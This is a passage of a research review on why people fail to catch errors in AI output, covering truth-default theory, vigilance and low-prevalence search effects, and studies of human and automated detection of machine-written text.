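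A general warning can still help. People tend to believe a claim more when they have seen it before, but Jalbert, Schwarz and Newman (2020) found in *Only Half of What I'll Tell You is True* that this effect shrinks when people expect falsehoods. Such a warning might help a referee who half-recognises an invented reference because other authors have copied it.

*The Limits of Conscious Deception Detection* (Stel and colleagues, 2020) reports that distrustful participants rated truth-tellers as more deceitful than liars, which is worse than guessing, and attributes this partly to false beliefs about how liars behave. Levine doubts this explanation. Averted eyes and fidgeting are almost unrelated to honesty, so relying on them should move accuracy towards chance, not far below it. He suspects that the few speakers in those experiments happened to include unusually smooth liars and awkward truth-tellers.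 His explanation is more likely, since hundreds of earlier results show judges performing slightly above chance.

Suspicion is much more useful when there is something to check. Levine expects deliberate thought to improve accuracy when people know the background, can judge whether a statement is plausible, and can compare it with facts. Suspicion doesn't help someone judging a stranger on video, who can only watch more closely, but a referee who doubts a reference can search for it.

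### Default or informed guess?

Street (2015), in *ALIED*, disputes that belief is a default. In his account, the adaptive lie detector, people use both evidence about the particular statement, such as its level of detail or a confession that it is false, and knowledge about statements in general, such as the belief that salespeople often lie. When the evidence about a statement is weak, they rely more on what they know about the setting. On this account, truth bias is an informed guess. People with little else to go on answer "true" because most people tell the truth most of the time.

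The same reasoning should bias people towards disbelief when they expect lies. Street cites research that found this bias in police officers, who expect suspects to lie. He also cites experiments in which judges showed less truth bias when they could answer "unsure", which suggests that some of the "true" answers in the standard experiment are forced guesses. *The Source of the Truth Bias* found that truth bias did not depend on how much time judges had to think, which counts against explaining it as hasty thinking.

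Street's main complaint about truth-default theory is that its list of triggers is open-ended. If anything that makes a person suspect a lie counts as a trigger, it is hard to see what result could prove the theory wrong.

He proposes a test to separate the two accounts. Judges would hear mostly liars, know to expect this, and have little evidence about any single statement. As the share of lies grows, accuracy should fall if belief is a default and rise if it is a guess from context. If nine in ten messages were lies, judges with Bond and DePaulo's averages would score about 49%, while judges with an equally strong bias toward disbelief would score about 60%.

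The evidence is mixed. Levine has never found a bias towards disbelief in his own data, even among judges he had made suspicious, and Street accepts that suspicion sometimes weakens truth bias without reversing it. But *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* cites a meta-analysis of more than 190,000 participants in which people judging information online rejected true items more often than they accepted false ones. That fits Street's account well, because people know that the internet contains a lot of rubbish.

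But a clear result in Street's favour might not settle the matter, since a defender of the default could say that expecting lies is what triggers suspicion. Street's evidence also comes mainly from people who were asked to judge honesty, while the strongest evidence for the default comes from people who were not. The default may well explain why people seldom consider whether someone is honest, and Street's account may explain how they decide once they do. Researchers could test this by putting people in a setting where lies are common, asking them nothing about honesty, and counting how often they mention it.

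Both accounts predict that a referee will believe a colleague's reference list, but they differ on what would change her mind. If she is guessing from context, accurate figures on how often submissions contain invented references should make her behave differently. If it never occurs to her to question the list, she may know the figures and still not think of them while reading.

### From lies to machine errors

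In *Automated Trust*, Levine (2026) applies truth-default theory to AI, starting with students who used hallucinated references. He argues that most information is accurate enough, that fact-checking is the best way to find the exceptions, and that people do not think to check without a trigger. He also discusses using AI to detect lies. *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* (Markowitz and Levine, 2025) reports 12 studies in which Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model since replaced by newer ones, judged whether people were lying. Its best result was 57.7%, hardly better than the human average.

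A language model's error is usually not a lie, however. *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* points out that a false statement is a lie only if the speaker intends to deceive. Only part of the theory depends on that intention.

Two of the things that make people suspect a lie are an apparent motive and a dishonest manner. A referee who learns that an author owns shares in a drug company has a reason to doubt claims about its drug, but nobody stands to gain when a chatbot credits an article on watermarking to two people who never wrote it. A nervous liar may stumble, while a language model writes equally smoothly whether it is right or wrong. According to *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), readers find fluent, well-organised output more trustworthy whether or not it is accurate. They also trust output more when it contains references, even invented ones, until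 they check them and find them wrong.

The other triggers don't require a liar, only a reader who notices that something is wrong. A chatbot's apology in the middle of a case report makes the text incoherent and should make anyone who reads that sentence suspicious. An invented reference conflicts with the facts, though seldom with facts that a referee already knows. A warning from someone else works the same way for errors as for lies, as the anonymous email to The Martello Journal's editors showed. The default doesn't require a liar either, since it describes a reader who doesn't question the text.

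The justification for trusting by default does change with AI. Trusting a colleague makes sense because most colleagues are honest, but an honest author can still paste in a reference without checking it, and a referee who rightly trusts that author may pass a citation to a work that does not exist. Readers who use a chatbot directly have to rely on the tool's accuracy, since no person is vouching for the answer. *New sources of inaccuracy* (2025) warns that people may treat AI output like a traditional source of information, although even the best tools produce some false statements.

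The percentages from lie-detection experiments should not be applied to AI review. The judges who scored 54% had nothing to look up, and paying closer attention could not have helped them much. Reviewers of a reference list can look the works up, so failing to ask whether the works are real does more harm than a similar failure did among the judges.

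## Why rare faults are missed: radar watches and X-ray search

Telling referees to look for invented references solves only part of the problem, because people who know what they are looking for still miss it when it seldom appears. Psychologists have studied such misses since the Second World War, mainly among radar operators, who watch a screen for hours waiting for a brief signal, and airport screeners, who search bag after bag for a weapon that is almost never there. Checking AI output is more like searching bags, but the research began with radar.

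### Two hours at the clock

In 1943 the British commissioned the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why airborne radar operators were missing German submarines, as *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts. He built a simplified version of their task, in which a pointer moved round a plain dial in small jumps, about one a second. A dozen times every half-hour, it jumped twice as far. Participants watched it for two hours and pressed a button whenever they saw a double jump.

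In work Mackworth published in 1948, performance dropped by 10 to 15% after about half an hour. This fall in detection over a watch is called the vigilance decrement. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the 75 years of research that followed. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decrement. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, which is discouraging for organisations that rely on reminding reviewers to be careful.

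One of the two main explanations is understimulation, meaning that the task is so monotonous that attention drifts. The telephone call supports this, since answering a phone breaks the monotony without giving much rest. The other explanation is that watching is hard work and uses up limited mental resources. People often report more distress and a heavier workload after a long watch, which would be hard to explain if the task only bored them. Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, finds more support in the literature for exhausted resources. Klein and Feltmate doubt that any single explanation will cover all the results, and think several causes usually operate at once.

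### What declines during a watch

The fall in detection could come from lower sensitivity or a stricter criterion. Researchers have disagreed about which since 1963, when Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found only a stricter criterion, while Jane Mackworth and a colleague found falling sensitivity. In the 1970s John Swets, who helped develop signal detection theory, reviewed the evidence and concluded that the criterion consistently becomes stricter. Sensitivity fell only in some experiments, typically by about 20%. A later meta-analysis of 138 experimental conditions found that sensitivity fell in the great majority.

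Some of that loss may come from how researchers calculate sensitivity. Suppose a watcher's d′ stays at 4, and her hit rate falls from 84% to 69% only because she has become more reluctant to respond. Her false-alarm rate should then fall from about 0.13% to 0.02%. But if each half of the watch contains only 500 non-signals, she may well make no false alarms in either half. The researcher sees fewer hits and an unchanged false-alarm rate, and calculates that d′ has fallen by half a unit.

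Thomson and colleagues, who raised this objection, tested it by asking people to respond whenever a word named a four-legged creature. For some participants they added decoys, the names of creatures without four legs, to draw more false alarms. When they compared only the responses to targets and decoys, the criterion had become stricter but sensitivity had not fallen. Klein and Feltmate accept that low false-alarm rates can make sensitivity appear to fall when it has not, but they think it unwarranted to dismiss loss of sensitivity altogether. They also point to lapses of attention, since someone who is daydreaming does not respond. Her hits and false alarms both fall, and the data look much like a stricter criterion and lower sensitivity together.

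A fairly simple explanation for the stricter criterion is that people tend to start a watch expecting more signals than they will get, and respond less readily as they learn how rare signals are. Klein and Feltmate cite an analysis of 30 published studies that strongly supports this explanation. If it is right, part of what looks like tiredness is people correctly learning the base rate.

### An hour of X-ray images

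*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* emphasises that a radar signal disappears if the operator looks away, whereas an X-ray image stays on the screen until the screener moves on. A manuscript or code file also stays in view. By 1971 Broadbent had concluded that detection does not decline over a watch when the signals are not brief.

The European Union limits airport screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray inspection, a rule that probably rests on laboratory studies of vigilance. Buser and her colleagues tested whether screeners need this limit by having 71 professional screeners inspect images for an hour, some with a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes and others with none. Sensitivity did not decline in either group. Breaks made no difference to detection, although the screeners without them reported more distress.

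Her team then spent four months at an international airport, where 22 screeners inspected real baggage for up to an hour at a time. Software added pictures of weapons to a small share of the images to measure the screeners' hit rate. The hit rate fell over a session only when screeners processed many images a minute. They also became faster and sent fewer bags for a manual search, which suggests they were saving effort by flagging less. Screeners in this group said about half an hour was the ideal session length.

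These results make pace look like a bigger risk than time on task alone, at least within the first hour. They provide little evidence about someone who reviews documents all day.

### The effect of rarity

In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to search displays somewhat like those baggage screeners see. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only one display in 100 did. This tendency to miss a larger share of targets when they are rare is called the prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists later experiments that found it with letters, road hazards, baggage, mammograms and skin lesions.

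Training does not remove the tendency to miss rare targets. Wolfe and colleagues found it in newly trained US airport screeners in 2013. In *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, specialists missed 30% of cancers when the images came up in their ordinary clinical work, but 12% of the same cancers when a much larger share of the images showed cancer. The cancers were no harder to see in the clinic, though clinics may differ from experiments in other ways, such as interruptions.

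*Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search* (Wolfe and Van Wert, 2010) attributes the effect to two separate thresholds. A searcher examines objects one at a time. Her decision criterion is how much evidence she needs before she calls an object a target, and her quitting threshold determines how long she searches before she answers that there is no target. When targets are rare, "no target" is nearly always the right answer, so she demands more evidence from each object and gives up sooner. In the experiments, both thresholds changed with prevalence, while sensitivity stayed the same.

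The criterion also shifts toward "present" when targets are common. When 98% of simulated bags contained a target, false alarms rose, according to the abstract that Schneier (2010) reproduces in *The Limits of Visual Inspection*. But people did not answer "present" any faster, even though it was nearly always correct. This counts against the idea that they simply rush the more common answer.

Eye-tracking studies support the idea of a quitting threshold. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that searchers look at fewer of the objects in each image as targets become rarer. A referee who checked a manuscript this way would skip some of the references and assume the odd-looking ones were fine.

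People have little voluntary control over any of this. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* warns that searchers cannot overcome the effect by telling themselves that the rare target is important. Knowing the base rate is not enough to produce the effect. Buser told her screeners beforehand how many images would contain a weapon, but their criterion still shifted with experience and settled only after the first 20 minutes.

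### How solid the finding is

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Low prevalence made the criterion stricter by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, a very large shift, but had no reliable effect on sensitivity. The paper found no evidence that professionals were less affected than novices. The true average shift is probably smaller, because the more precise studies found smaller shifts, a pattern that can arise when small studies with weak results go unpublished. The analysis also left out more than half of the qualifying comparisons because the publications did not report enough data.

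Some experiments have found no effect of rarity. In *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, even novices were no more likely to miss rare lesions than common ones, perhaps because the task was fairly easy.

The shift in criterion was larger when the experimenters told people after every image whether they had been right. With rare targets, nearly all of that feedback confirms that nothing was there. Most people who check AI output get no such feedback, so their criterion may move less than it did in the laboratory. In some classification tasks without feedback, people instead widen a category as its members become rarer, so a reviewer who seldom sees a serious fault might start flagging trivial ones.

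### Hasty keypresses

*Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) argued that many of these misses are mistaken key presses. Twenty young adults searched for a tool among pictures of toys, fruit, clothing and birds, pressing one key for "present" and another for "absent". Half of them could also press a third key during the next display to reverse their previous answer. Participants got no feedback, but a notice on the screen showed whether targets would be common or rare.

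| Share of displays with a target | Missed, no correction allowed | Missed, before corrections | Missed, after corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

Without the third key, misses tripled as targets became rare. People with the key used it to correct well over half of their misses at the lowest prevalence, and almost never used it for anything else. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that searchers had often seen the tool but had already pressed "absent" out of habit.

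The conclusion that prevalence no longer mattered may have been premature. Even after corrections were counted, the miss rate rose from 4% to 10% as targets became rarer. The rise was not statistically significant, but only ten people had the correction key, and each saw just 20 targets in the rarest condition. An experiment that small could easily fail to confirm a real doubling.

Other experiments by Wolfe's group are also evidence against haste as the explanation for the misses. In one, penalties for answering too fast slowed people down, but miss rates stayed fairly high. Fleck and Mitroff objected in their 2007 paper that participants might have waited before starting to search. In 2009 Michael Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe let people correct their answers while searching simulated baggage, and the prevalence effect persisted. The eye-tracking results are also hard to explain as slips,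 because a person cannot have noticed a target she never looked at.

Fleck and Mitroff did not expect hasty responses to explain misses in radiology, since radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an image, and they cited a study that had found no prevalence effect. The later mammography result, 30% against 12%, suggests that rarity also affects people who work slowly. Both sides are probably right about different tasks. Letting reviewers undo an answer should help those who approve hundreds of short outputs in quick succession, but it will do little for a referee who spent an afternoon on a paper and never looked at the faulty reference.

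Mitroff himself later found a severe form of the effect. In *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, he and Adam Biggs analysed millions of searches from Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players look for illegal items in baggage. Players spotted 92% of items that appeared in more than 1% of searches, but only 27% of those that appeared in less than 0.15%, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Some of the rarest items may also have been unfamiliar or hard to see. Still, how often each kind of target appears seems to matter, as well as how often targets appear overall. A reviewer who finds a clumsy sentence in every second AI output may still miss an invented reference. Xu and colleagues checked 2.2 million references and found that about one in 3,000 was invalid.

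### Covert tests at checkpoints

Airports also test screeners by sending people through checkpoints with prohibited items in their baggage. Buser and her colleagues analysed 1,194 such tests at one international airport over four years and found that screeners missed the item in 20.5% of them. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites much higher miss rates for baggage screeners, up to 95%.

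Covert tests have a major advantage over laboratory searches because the screeners are doing their real job and do not know which bag is the test. But the result depends heavily on what the testers carry and how well they hide it, so results of 20% at one airport and 95% elsewhere do not show that one set of screeners is five times worse. The detection rate also leaves out false alarms.

These tests show that trained people doing a job with obvious stakes can miss a substantial share of what they are there to find. They don't isolate the effect of rarity, which would require testing the same items, equally well hidden, at checkpoints where weapons were common. Individual screeners took only about two and a half tests each on average, far too few to distinguish skill from luck.

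### When the system improves

If the prevalence effect applies to AI output, reviewers become more likely to miss each remaining fault as a system becomes more reliable. This is an inference from other kinds of search. The experiments that Caruso and colleagues combined used medical images, simulated baggage, objects, shapes and letters, but a reviewer of AI output may need to open files, run code or search for a source besides looking at it. *No stone unturned* (2026) reports that prevalence effects differ when people have to handle objects to search them, so the size of the effect could well differ for reviewers of AI output.

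The miss rates from Fleck and Mitroff's participants who could not correct themselves give a rough idea of what might happen. Suppose an organisation reviews 1,000 AI outputs a month, and successive versions of the system reduce the share of faulty outputs from 50% to 10% and then to 2%:

| Faulty outputs | Share missed | Faults that escape | Faults caught | Outputs reviewed per fault caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
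| 500 | 10% | 50 | 450 | about 2 |
| 100 | 19% | 19 | 81 | about 12 |
| 20 | 31% | about 6 | about 14 | about 72 |

The reviewers miss three times as large a share of the faults, but there are 25 times fewer faults to miss, so the number that escape falls from 50 to about six. The better system is therefore safer for the people who use its outputs. More faults would escape only if the miss rate grew by a larger factor than the number of faults shrank. That is impossible here, because the latest version has only 20 faults, so fewer than 50 would escape even if the reviewers caught none.

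That reassurance depends on the amount of work staying the same. If the organisation responds to the improvement by producing ten times as many outputs, about 62 faults a month will escape, more than at the start. It also depends on the faults being equally serious. If the new versions eliminated mainly harmless slips and dangerous errors stayed as common as before, reviewers who had got used to clean outputs might miss more of the dangerous ones.

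The last column shows that the reviewer finds a fault in about every second output from the first version, but only one in about every 72 from the latest. An organisation that judges her by how many faults she finds may decide it no longer needs her. If it stops reviewing, the number of faults reaching users rises from about six a month to 20.

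## Can readers recognise machine-written text?

A referee who could tell that a chatbot had written a manuscript would know to check its references before reading further. Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether people can tell. In some, readers do no better than chance, while in one a panel of five readers classified 299 of 300 articles correctly. The results differ mostly because the experiments used different readers and texts and asked the question in different ways.

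### Results near chance

The view that readers can't reliably recognise machine-written text took hold before ChatGPT existed. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) asked 780 online workers to judge whether people or machines had written five passages each from stories, local news or recipes. The workers were right 57.9% of the time when the machine-written passages came from GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and 49.9% of the time when they came from its successor, GPT-3. They felt about as sure of their answers in both cases. They mostly relied on spelling, grammar and style, and different workers cited the same feature as evidence for opposite answers. Three practice passages with explanations raised accuracy only to 55%.

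*Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2022) reports similar results from 4,600 participants, who read self-descriptions of the kind people post on job, dating and home-rental sites. The machine-written ones came from customised models of the GPT-3 generation. Participants were right 50 to 52% of the time, and paying them for right answers made almost no difference.

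These participants agreed with one another slightly more often than they would have by guessing at random, and they relied on the same misleading cues. They took grammatical mistakes as a sign of a machine, although descriptions with mistakes were 15% less likely to be machine-written. They also took first-person writing and talk of family as signs of a person, although neither reliably distinguished human writing from machine writing.

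Nonsense and repetition were useful cues. Jakesch and colleagues asked a separate group to mark descriptions that were nonsensical or repetitive, without asking who wrote them. A simple rule that treated these marks as signs of a machine was right 58.8% of the time, compared with 51.7% for participants who judged the source directly. The misleading cues were also easy to exploit. When the researchers selected machine-written descriptions with features that readers associate with people, readers called 65.7% of them human, compared with only 51.7% of the descriptions that people had written.

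The more recent *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) concludes that people cannot reliably tell machine-written text from human-written text. The study collected 2,318 judgments of news fragments from 1,054 participants, who rated them on a slider from "machine" to "human". The machine-written fragments came from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and three small open models. Average ratings for machine and human text did not differ significantly.

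This is weak evidence, because about 98% of the fragments were machine-written. If the judgments followed the same split, only about 46 of them concerned human text, which is too few to rule out a modest ability to tell the difference. The paper's figures also conflict. It reports that each participant judged between 5 and 87 fragments, but also that 1,054 people made 2,318 judgments, an average of 2.2 each. This casts doubt on its finding that accuracy falls after about 30 fragments.

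In *TURING*, Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues (2026) used a design that suits the question much better. Their 214 participants judged 500 texts in ten genres, half of them written by several language models. They were right about 59% of the time, which is clearly better than chance given nearly 8,000 usable judgments. For a reader with no bias towards either answer, 59% corresponds to a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.46, twice that of the people who judged lies in Bond and DePaulo's synthesis. This is still poor, and two automated detectors reached 88% on the same collection.

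### Readers who are nearly always right

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, first hired five freelancers to identify machine-written text. Four never used language models, or used them only for things other than writing. The fifth edited machine-written text every day and made almost no mistakes. The researchers then hired four more people with backgrounds like the fifth's, and all four did well.

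Everyone first judged the same 60 magazine and newspaper articles, half written by journalists and half by GPT-4o. The four people with little experience with language models flagged 56.7% of the GPT-4o articles as machine-written, along with about 52% of the human ones. The five frequent users flagged 92.7% of the GPT-4o articles and 3.3% of the human ones. Those averages imply a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.1 for the first group and 3.3 for the second. The first group was nearly as confident as the second.

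The frequent users then judged 240 more articles. The machine-written ones came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from GPT-4o with a round of paraphrasing, and from o1-pro, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in December 2024. For the last batch, the researchers gave o1-pro a guide to the clues these readers relied on and told it to avoid them. Across all 300 articles, the five readers' majority vote was wrong once, when it classed an o1-pro article written without the guide as human-written.

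Wang, Xing and colleagues also looked for the upper limit of human ability in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025, presented at ACL 2026). They asked 19 language-technology researchers and students who knew language models well to judge texts in their native languages. Accuracy averaged 87.6% across 16 datasets, which covered nine languages and 11 models, including GPT-4o. It ranged from 100% on Russian news to 50.1% on Arabic tweets.

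| Study | Readers | Texts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues | 780 online workers | Single passages | 58% (GPT-2), 50% (GPT-3) |
| Jakesch and colleagues | 4,600 participants | Single self-descriptions | 50–52% |
| Kalashnikova and colleagues | 214 participants | Single texts, ten genres | 59% |
| Russell and colleagues | 4 people with little experience | Single articles | 52% |
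| Russell and colleagues | 5 frequent users | Single articles | 91% alone, 99.7% by majority |
| Wang and colleagues | 19 specialists | Mostly pairs of texts | 88% |

### Why the results differ

Readers' experience with chatbots matters most. The best evidence comes from Russell and colleagues, who had frequent and infrequent chatbot users read the same articles under the same rules. But the study had only nine readers, and the researchers chose four of the frequent users because they resembled someone who had already done well. The results show that some frequent users can recognise machine-written text well, but not how common this ability is among them.

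Frequent use of AI alone may not be enough to make someone good at recognising its text. In a Czech experiment with 254 people, described below, how often participants used AI did not predict how well they did. Russell's frequent users worked with language models on editing, copywriting and creative writing, so they had spent a lot of time reading machine-written sentences critically. Someone who mainly asks a chatbot for recipes or computer code gets less of that practice.

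Effort probably contributed too. Russell and colleagues paid $2 per article and required a paragraph explaining each verdict, while Clark and colleagues paid $1.25 for all five passages. Most professional reviewers put in an amount of effort between the two, though a referee with a deadline might read less carefully than either group.

Another difference is whether readers judge one text or two. Most of Wang's specialists saw a human text beside a machine-written one and only had to choose the human one. Signal detection theory predicts how much this helps. Suppose the evidence from human and machine texts forms two bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 1, whose means are d′ apart. An unbiased reader of single texts is then right with probability Φ(d′/2), where Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard bell curve below x. A reader of pairs can use the difference between the two texts'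 evidence, which has a mean of d′ and a standard deviation of √2, and so is right with probability Φ(d′/√2). A reader who scores 80% on single texts should therefore score about 88% on pairs with the same skill. Wang and colleagues did find single texts harder, though they also used different kinds of text for the two tasks. Reviewers seldom have a human version of the same document to compare.

Short texts give readers less evidence, which helps explain the poor result on tweets. Russell's articles ran to as many as 1,000 words, long enough for a habit of phrasing to recur several times. But genre can matter as much as length. On Vietnamese Wikipedia articles, Wang's annotator scored only 50.7%, even when shown pairs. Wikipedia has a uniform style, and language models have learned from a great deal of its text.

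#### Which cues readers used

Russell's inexperienced readers made some of the mistakes that Jakesch and colleagues had found. They suspected any unusual word or neutral tone, and expected people to write more correctly than machines. The frequent users knew which words language models overused at the time, such as "testament" and "crucial". They also noticed formulaic sentences, invented quotations in which every expert spoke the same way, and vaguely optimistic endings. One of them looked out for names, and an Emily or a Sarah appeared in 63% of the GPT-4o articles and 70% of the Claude ones.

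Wang's specialists recognised machine-written text partly by its lack of concrete detail and cultural knowledge. They also noticed headings and bullet points, which may have made their task artificially easy, because some of the human texts may have lost their formatting when researchers collected them.

Cues also go out of date. One of Russell's frequent users, who paid particular attention to vocabulary and had never used Claude, missed 20% of the Claude articles and wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in that batch. Another, who treated contractions and slang as signs of human writing, caught all of the Claude articles but only 16.7% of the ordinary o1-pro articles and none of those written to evade detection.

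A user can remove some cues by asking the model to avoid them. In a second test, on 13 of the datasets, Wang's annotators wrote new prompts that told the models to include specific details and avoid formulaic structures, and the annotators' average accuracy fell to 72.5%. They mostly judged texts in pairs, so their accuracy on single texts would probably be lower.

#### What a majority vote adds

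Russell's five readers caught an average of 74% of the o1-pro articles designed to evade them, but their majority vote caught all 30. Four of the readers each caught at least 86.7%, so they could outvote the fifth, who caught none. If their mistakes had been independent, the majority vote would have caught about 97% on average. The readers also looked for different things, which made it less likely that the same article would fool three of them.

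Voting helps weak readers much less. If five people each have a 59% chance of being right, as in the TURING study, and make unrelated mistakes, their majority is right about 67% of the time. People who share a misleading cue, such as trusting family anecdotes as a sign of human writing, don't get even that benefit, because they tend to be wrong about the same texts.

### Learning from feedback

Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, tested whether ordinary readers can quickly learn to recognise machine-written text. They showed 254 native Czech speakers pairs of passages, each about 100 words long, that continued the same text. The original author wrote one passage and GPT-4o wrote the other. About half the participants learned after each of 17 pairs whether they had been right, and the others saw their results only at the end. Nobody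 told participants which cues to look for.

Participants with immediate feedback chose correctly 65.1% of the time, against 55.4% for those without, and they improved over time. Several participants without feedback were wrong on most pairs, which suggests that they consistently read a cue the wrong way round. Participants tended to assume that the text that was easier to read was the human one, but those with feedback relied less on this assumption.

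Feedback reduced misplaced certainty without lowering people's confidence overall. Average confidence was almost the same in both groups, at 4.2 and 4.3 on a seven-point scale. But people without feedback were right less than half the time when they were most certain. With feedback, the most confident answers were much more accurate, although the overall link between confidence and accuracy in that group was not statistically significant once the analysis allowed for other factors.

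Jakesch and colleagues had also given some participants immediate feedback, but those participants still scored only 51.2%, plausibly because the self-descriptions they read offered less to learn from than the Czech passages. Even a rule based on the useful cues in those self-descriptions was right only 58.8% of the time. GPT-4o wrote the Czech passages at a setting that makes it always choose the most likely next word, which encourages repetition. In the example printed in the paper, a mushroom expert declares his love for one feature of mushrooms after another.

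The gain is real but modest. By the formula above, 65.1% on pairs corresponds to about 61% on single texts, roughly what untrained readers scored in the TURING study. The gain also comes from a single session with one model. Neither experiment tested how long the improvement lasts, and Russell's reader who stopped recognising OpenAI's newer model shows how it might wear off. Most reviewers would not notice the decline, because nobody tells them which of the texts they approved were machine-written.

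### Exam answers that nobody warned about

All of these readers knew that some of the texts were machine-written. Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues (2024) came much closer to ordinary review in *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*. In summer 2023, they created accounts for 33 fictitious psychology students at the University of Reading and submitted GPT-4's answers to real take-home exams in five modules. University managers had approved the test, but the markers did not know about it.

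The researchers pasted in the answers, removing only the reference lists. None of the answers contained the kind of chatbot disclaimer common in the Academ-AI collection, so the markers had none to catch. The 63 submissions made up about 5% of the total. Some consisted of four short answers, and others were essays of about 1,500 words.

Markers flagged four of the 63 submissions (6%) for any kind of misconduct or poor practice, and mentioned AI in two of them (3% of the total). They flagged none of the 17 essays, so longer texts did not help here. The fictitious students also scored about half a degree class higher on average than the real ones, so a marker looking for weak work would have had little reason to suspect them.

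Nearly all the markers who attended the debriefing sessions said they had been aware of the threat from ChatGPT. It was in the news daily, colleagues discussed it, and the school had issued guidance to look out for answers that seemed too good to be true and citations that did not support the claims. Like the referees who know that chatbots invent references, the markers apparently did not apply this knowledge to most of the work in front of them, as the truth default would predict.

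#### Why 6% and 59% are not comparable

The markers' 6% and the TURING participants' 59% measure different things, so they don't show that people are ten times worse in real life. The 6% is a hit rate, the share of machine-written submissions that were flagged, while the 59% is the share of all verdicts that were right. Flagging nobody would have been right for about 95% of the exam submissions, assuming that the real students had written their own, but for only 50% of the TURING texts.

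Participants in an experiment must label every text "human" or "machine", and a wrong label harms nobody. A marker has to consider unprompted, while grading, whether a machine wrote the answer, and then decide whether to start a misconduct case against the student. An answer counts as missed here whether the marker suspected nothing or had doubts but let it pass.

The low share of machine-written work also makes it reasonable to flag very little. There were 18 real submissions for every fictitious one. Suppose a marker knew this ratio, had the same sensitivity as the TURING participants (a d′ of 0.46), and wanted each accusation to be more likely right than wrong. She would need evidence that was more than 18 times as likely to appear in a machine's submission as in a student's. Practically no submission would look that suspicious to her, so she should accuse nobody based on the prose alone.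 She would need something she could check, such as a reference that does not exist.

Scarfe and colleagues do not report how many of the real students' submissions markers flagged, so the markers' sensitivity is unknown. At a 6% hit rate, markers picking at random would have flagged about 72 of the 1,134 real submissions. Markers as sensitive as the TURING participants would have flagged about 27, and markers as sensitive as Russell's frequent users would have flagged almost none. The four hits are equally consistent with all three possibilities. Even a full count would be hard to interpret, because some real students had probably used AI.

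The exam test does measure how much the review process caught, though with only 63 cases the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 15%. Even a 15% chance of being caught would not deter a student. The test also covered only one department, in the first year of widespread chatbot use, before most universities had adapted.

### People and automated detectors

A detector gives each text a score and classifies it as machine-written if the score exceeds a threshold. This threshold works like a human reader's criterion, except that an organisation can set it exactly. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, propose starting from a policy cap, the largest share of human-written texts that an institution is willing to flag. They then adjust each detector's threshold to meet the cap and compare how much machine-written text each one still catches.

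Researchers tested four detectors on 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, reviews, novels and résumés, and on matching passages from GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Pangram, a commercial detector, almost never mistook human text for machine text, or the reverse, on medium and long passages. On short ones its error rates generally stayed below 1%, according to The Decoder, a news site on AI. It was the only detector that could keep the share of human passages wrongly flagged to 0.5% or less while still catching machine text. GPTZero and OriginalityAI, also commercial, did well on longer passages but were vulnerable to "humanizers", tools that rewrite machine text to disguise it.

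The choice of detector matters a great deal. The fourth detector, RoBERTa, was a free program trained on the output of GPT-2. A summary from the economists' own institute, BFI's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), reports that open-source detection misclassified up to 78% of human text as machine-written. At that rate, an institution that used it to find cheats would accuse most of its honest students.

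Russell and colleagues ran detectors on the same 300 articles that their frequent users judged, so the two can be compared directly. The table applies the rates to an exam with the mix that Scarfe and colleagues created. The first row is based on the 60 articles that the inexperienced readers judged.

| Who decides | Machine-written submissions caught, of 63 | Honest students accused, of 1,134 |
|---|---|---|
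| One reader with little experience | 36 | about 590 |
| One frequent user of language models | 55 | about 64 |
| Majority of five frequent users | 63 | 0 |
| GPTZero | 54 | about 8 |
| Pangram | 62 | about 23 |

These are only rough illustrations, because exam answers differ from magazine articles. A single frequent user, though far better than most people, would accuse more honest students than guilty ones. The panel's zero is based on 150 human articles, so its true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 2%, or 23 students. The detectors' figures are equally uncertain, since GPTZero's is based on one false alarm and Pangram's on three. At Jabarian and Imas's cap of 0.5%, about six students would be falsely accused.

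The panel is also expensive. Paying five readers $2 each per submission would cost nearly $12,000 for these 1,197 submissions. But the readers can explain their judgments. A student can respond to the claim that her quotations all sound alike, but she can do little to contest a score given without reasons.

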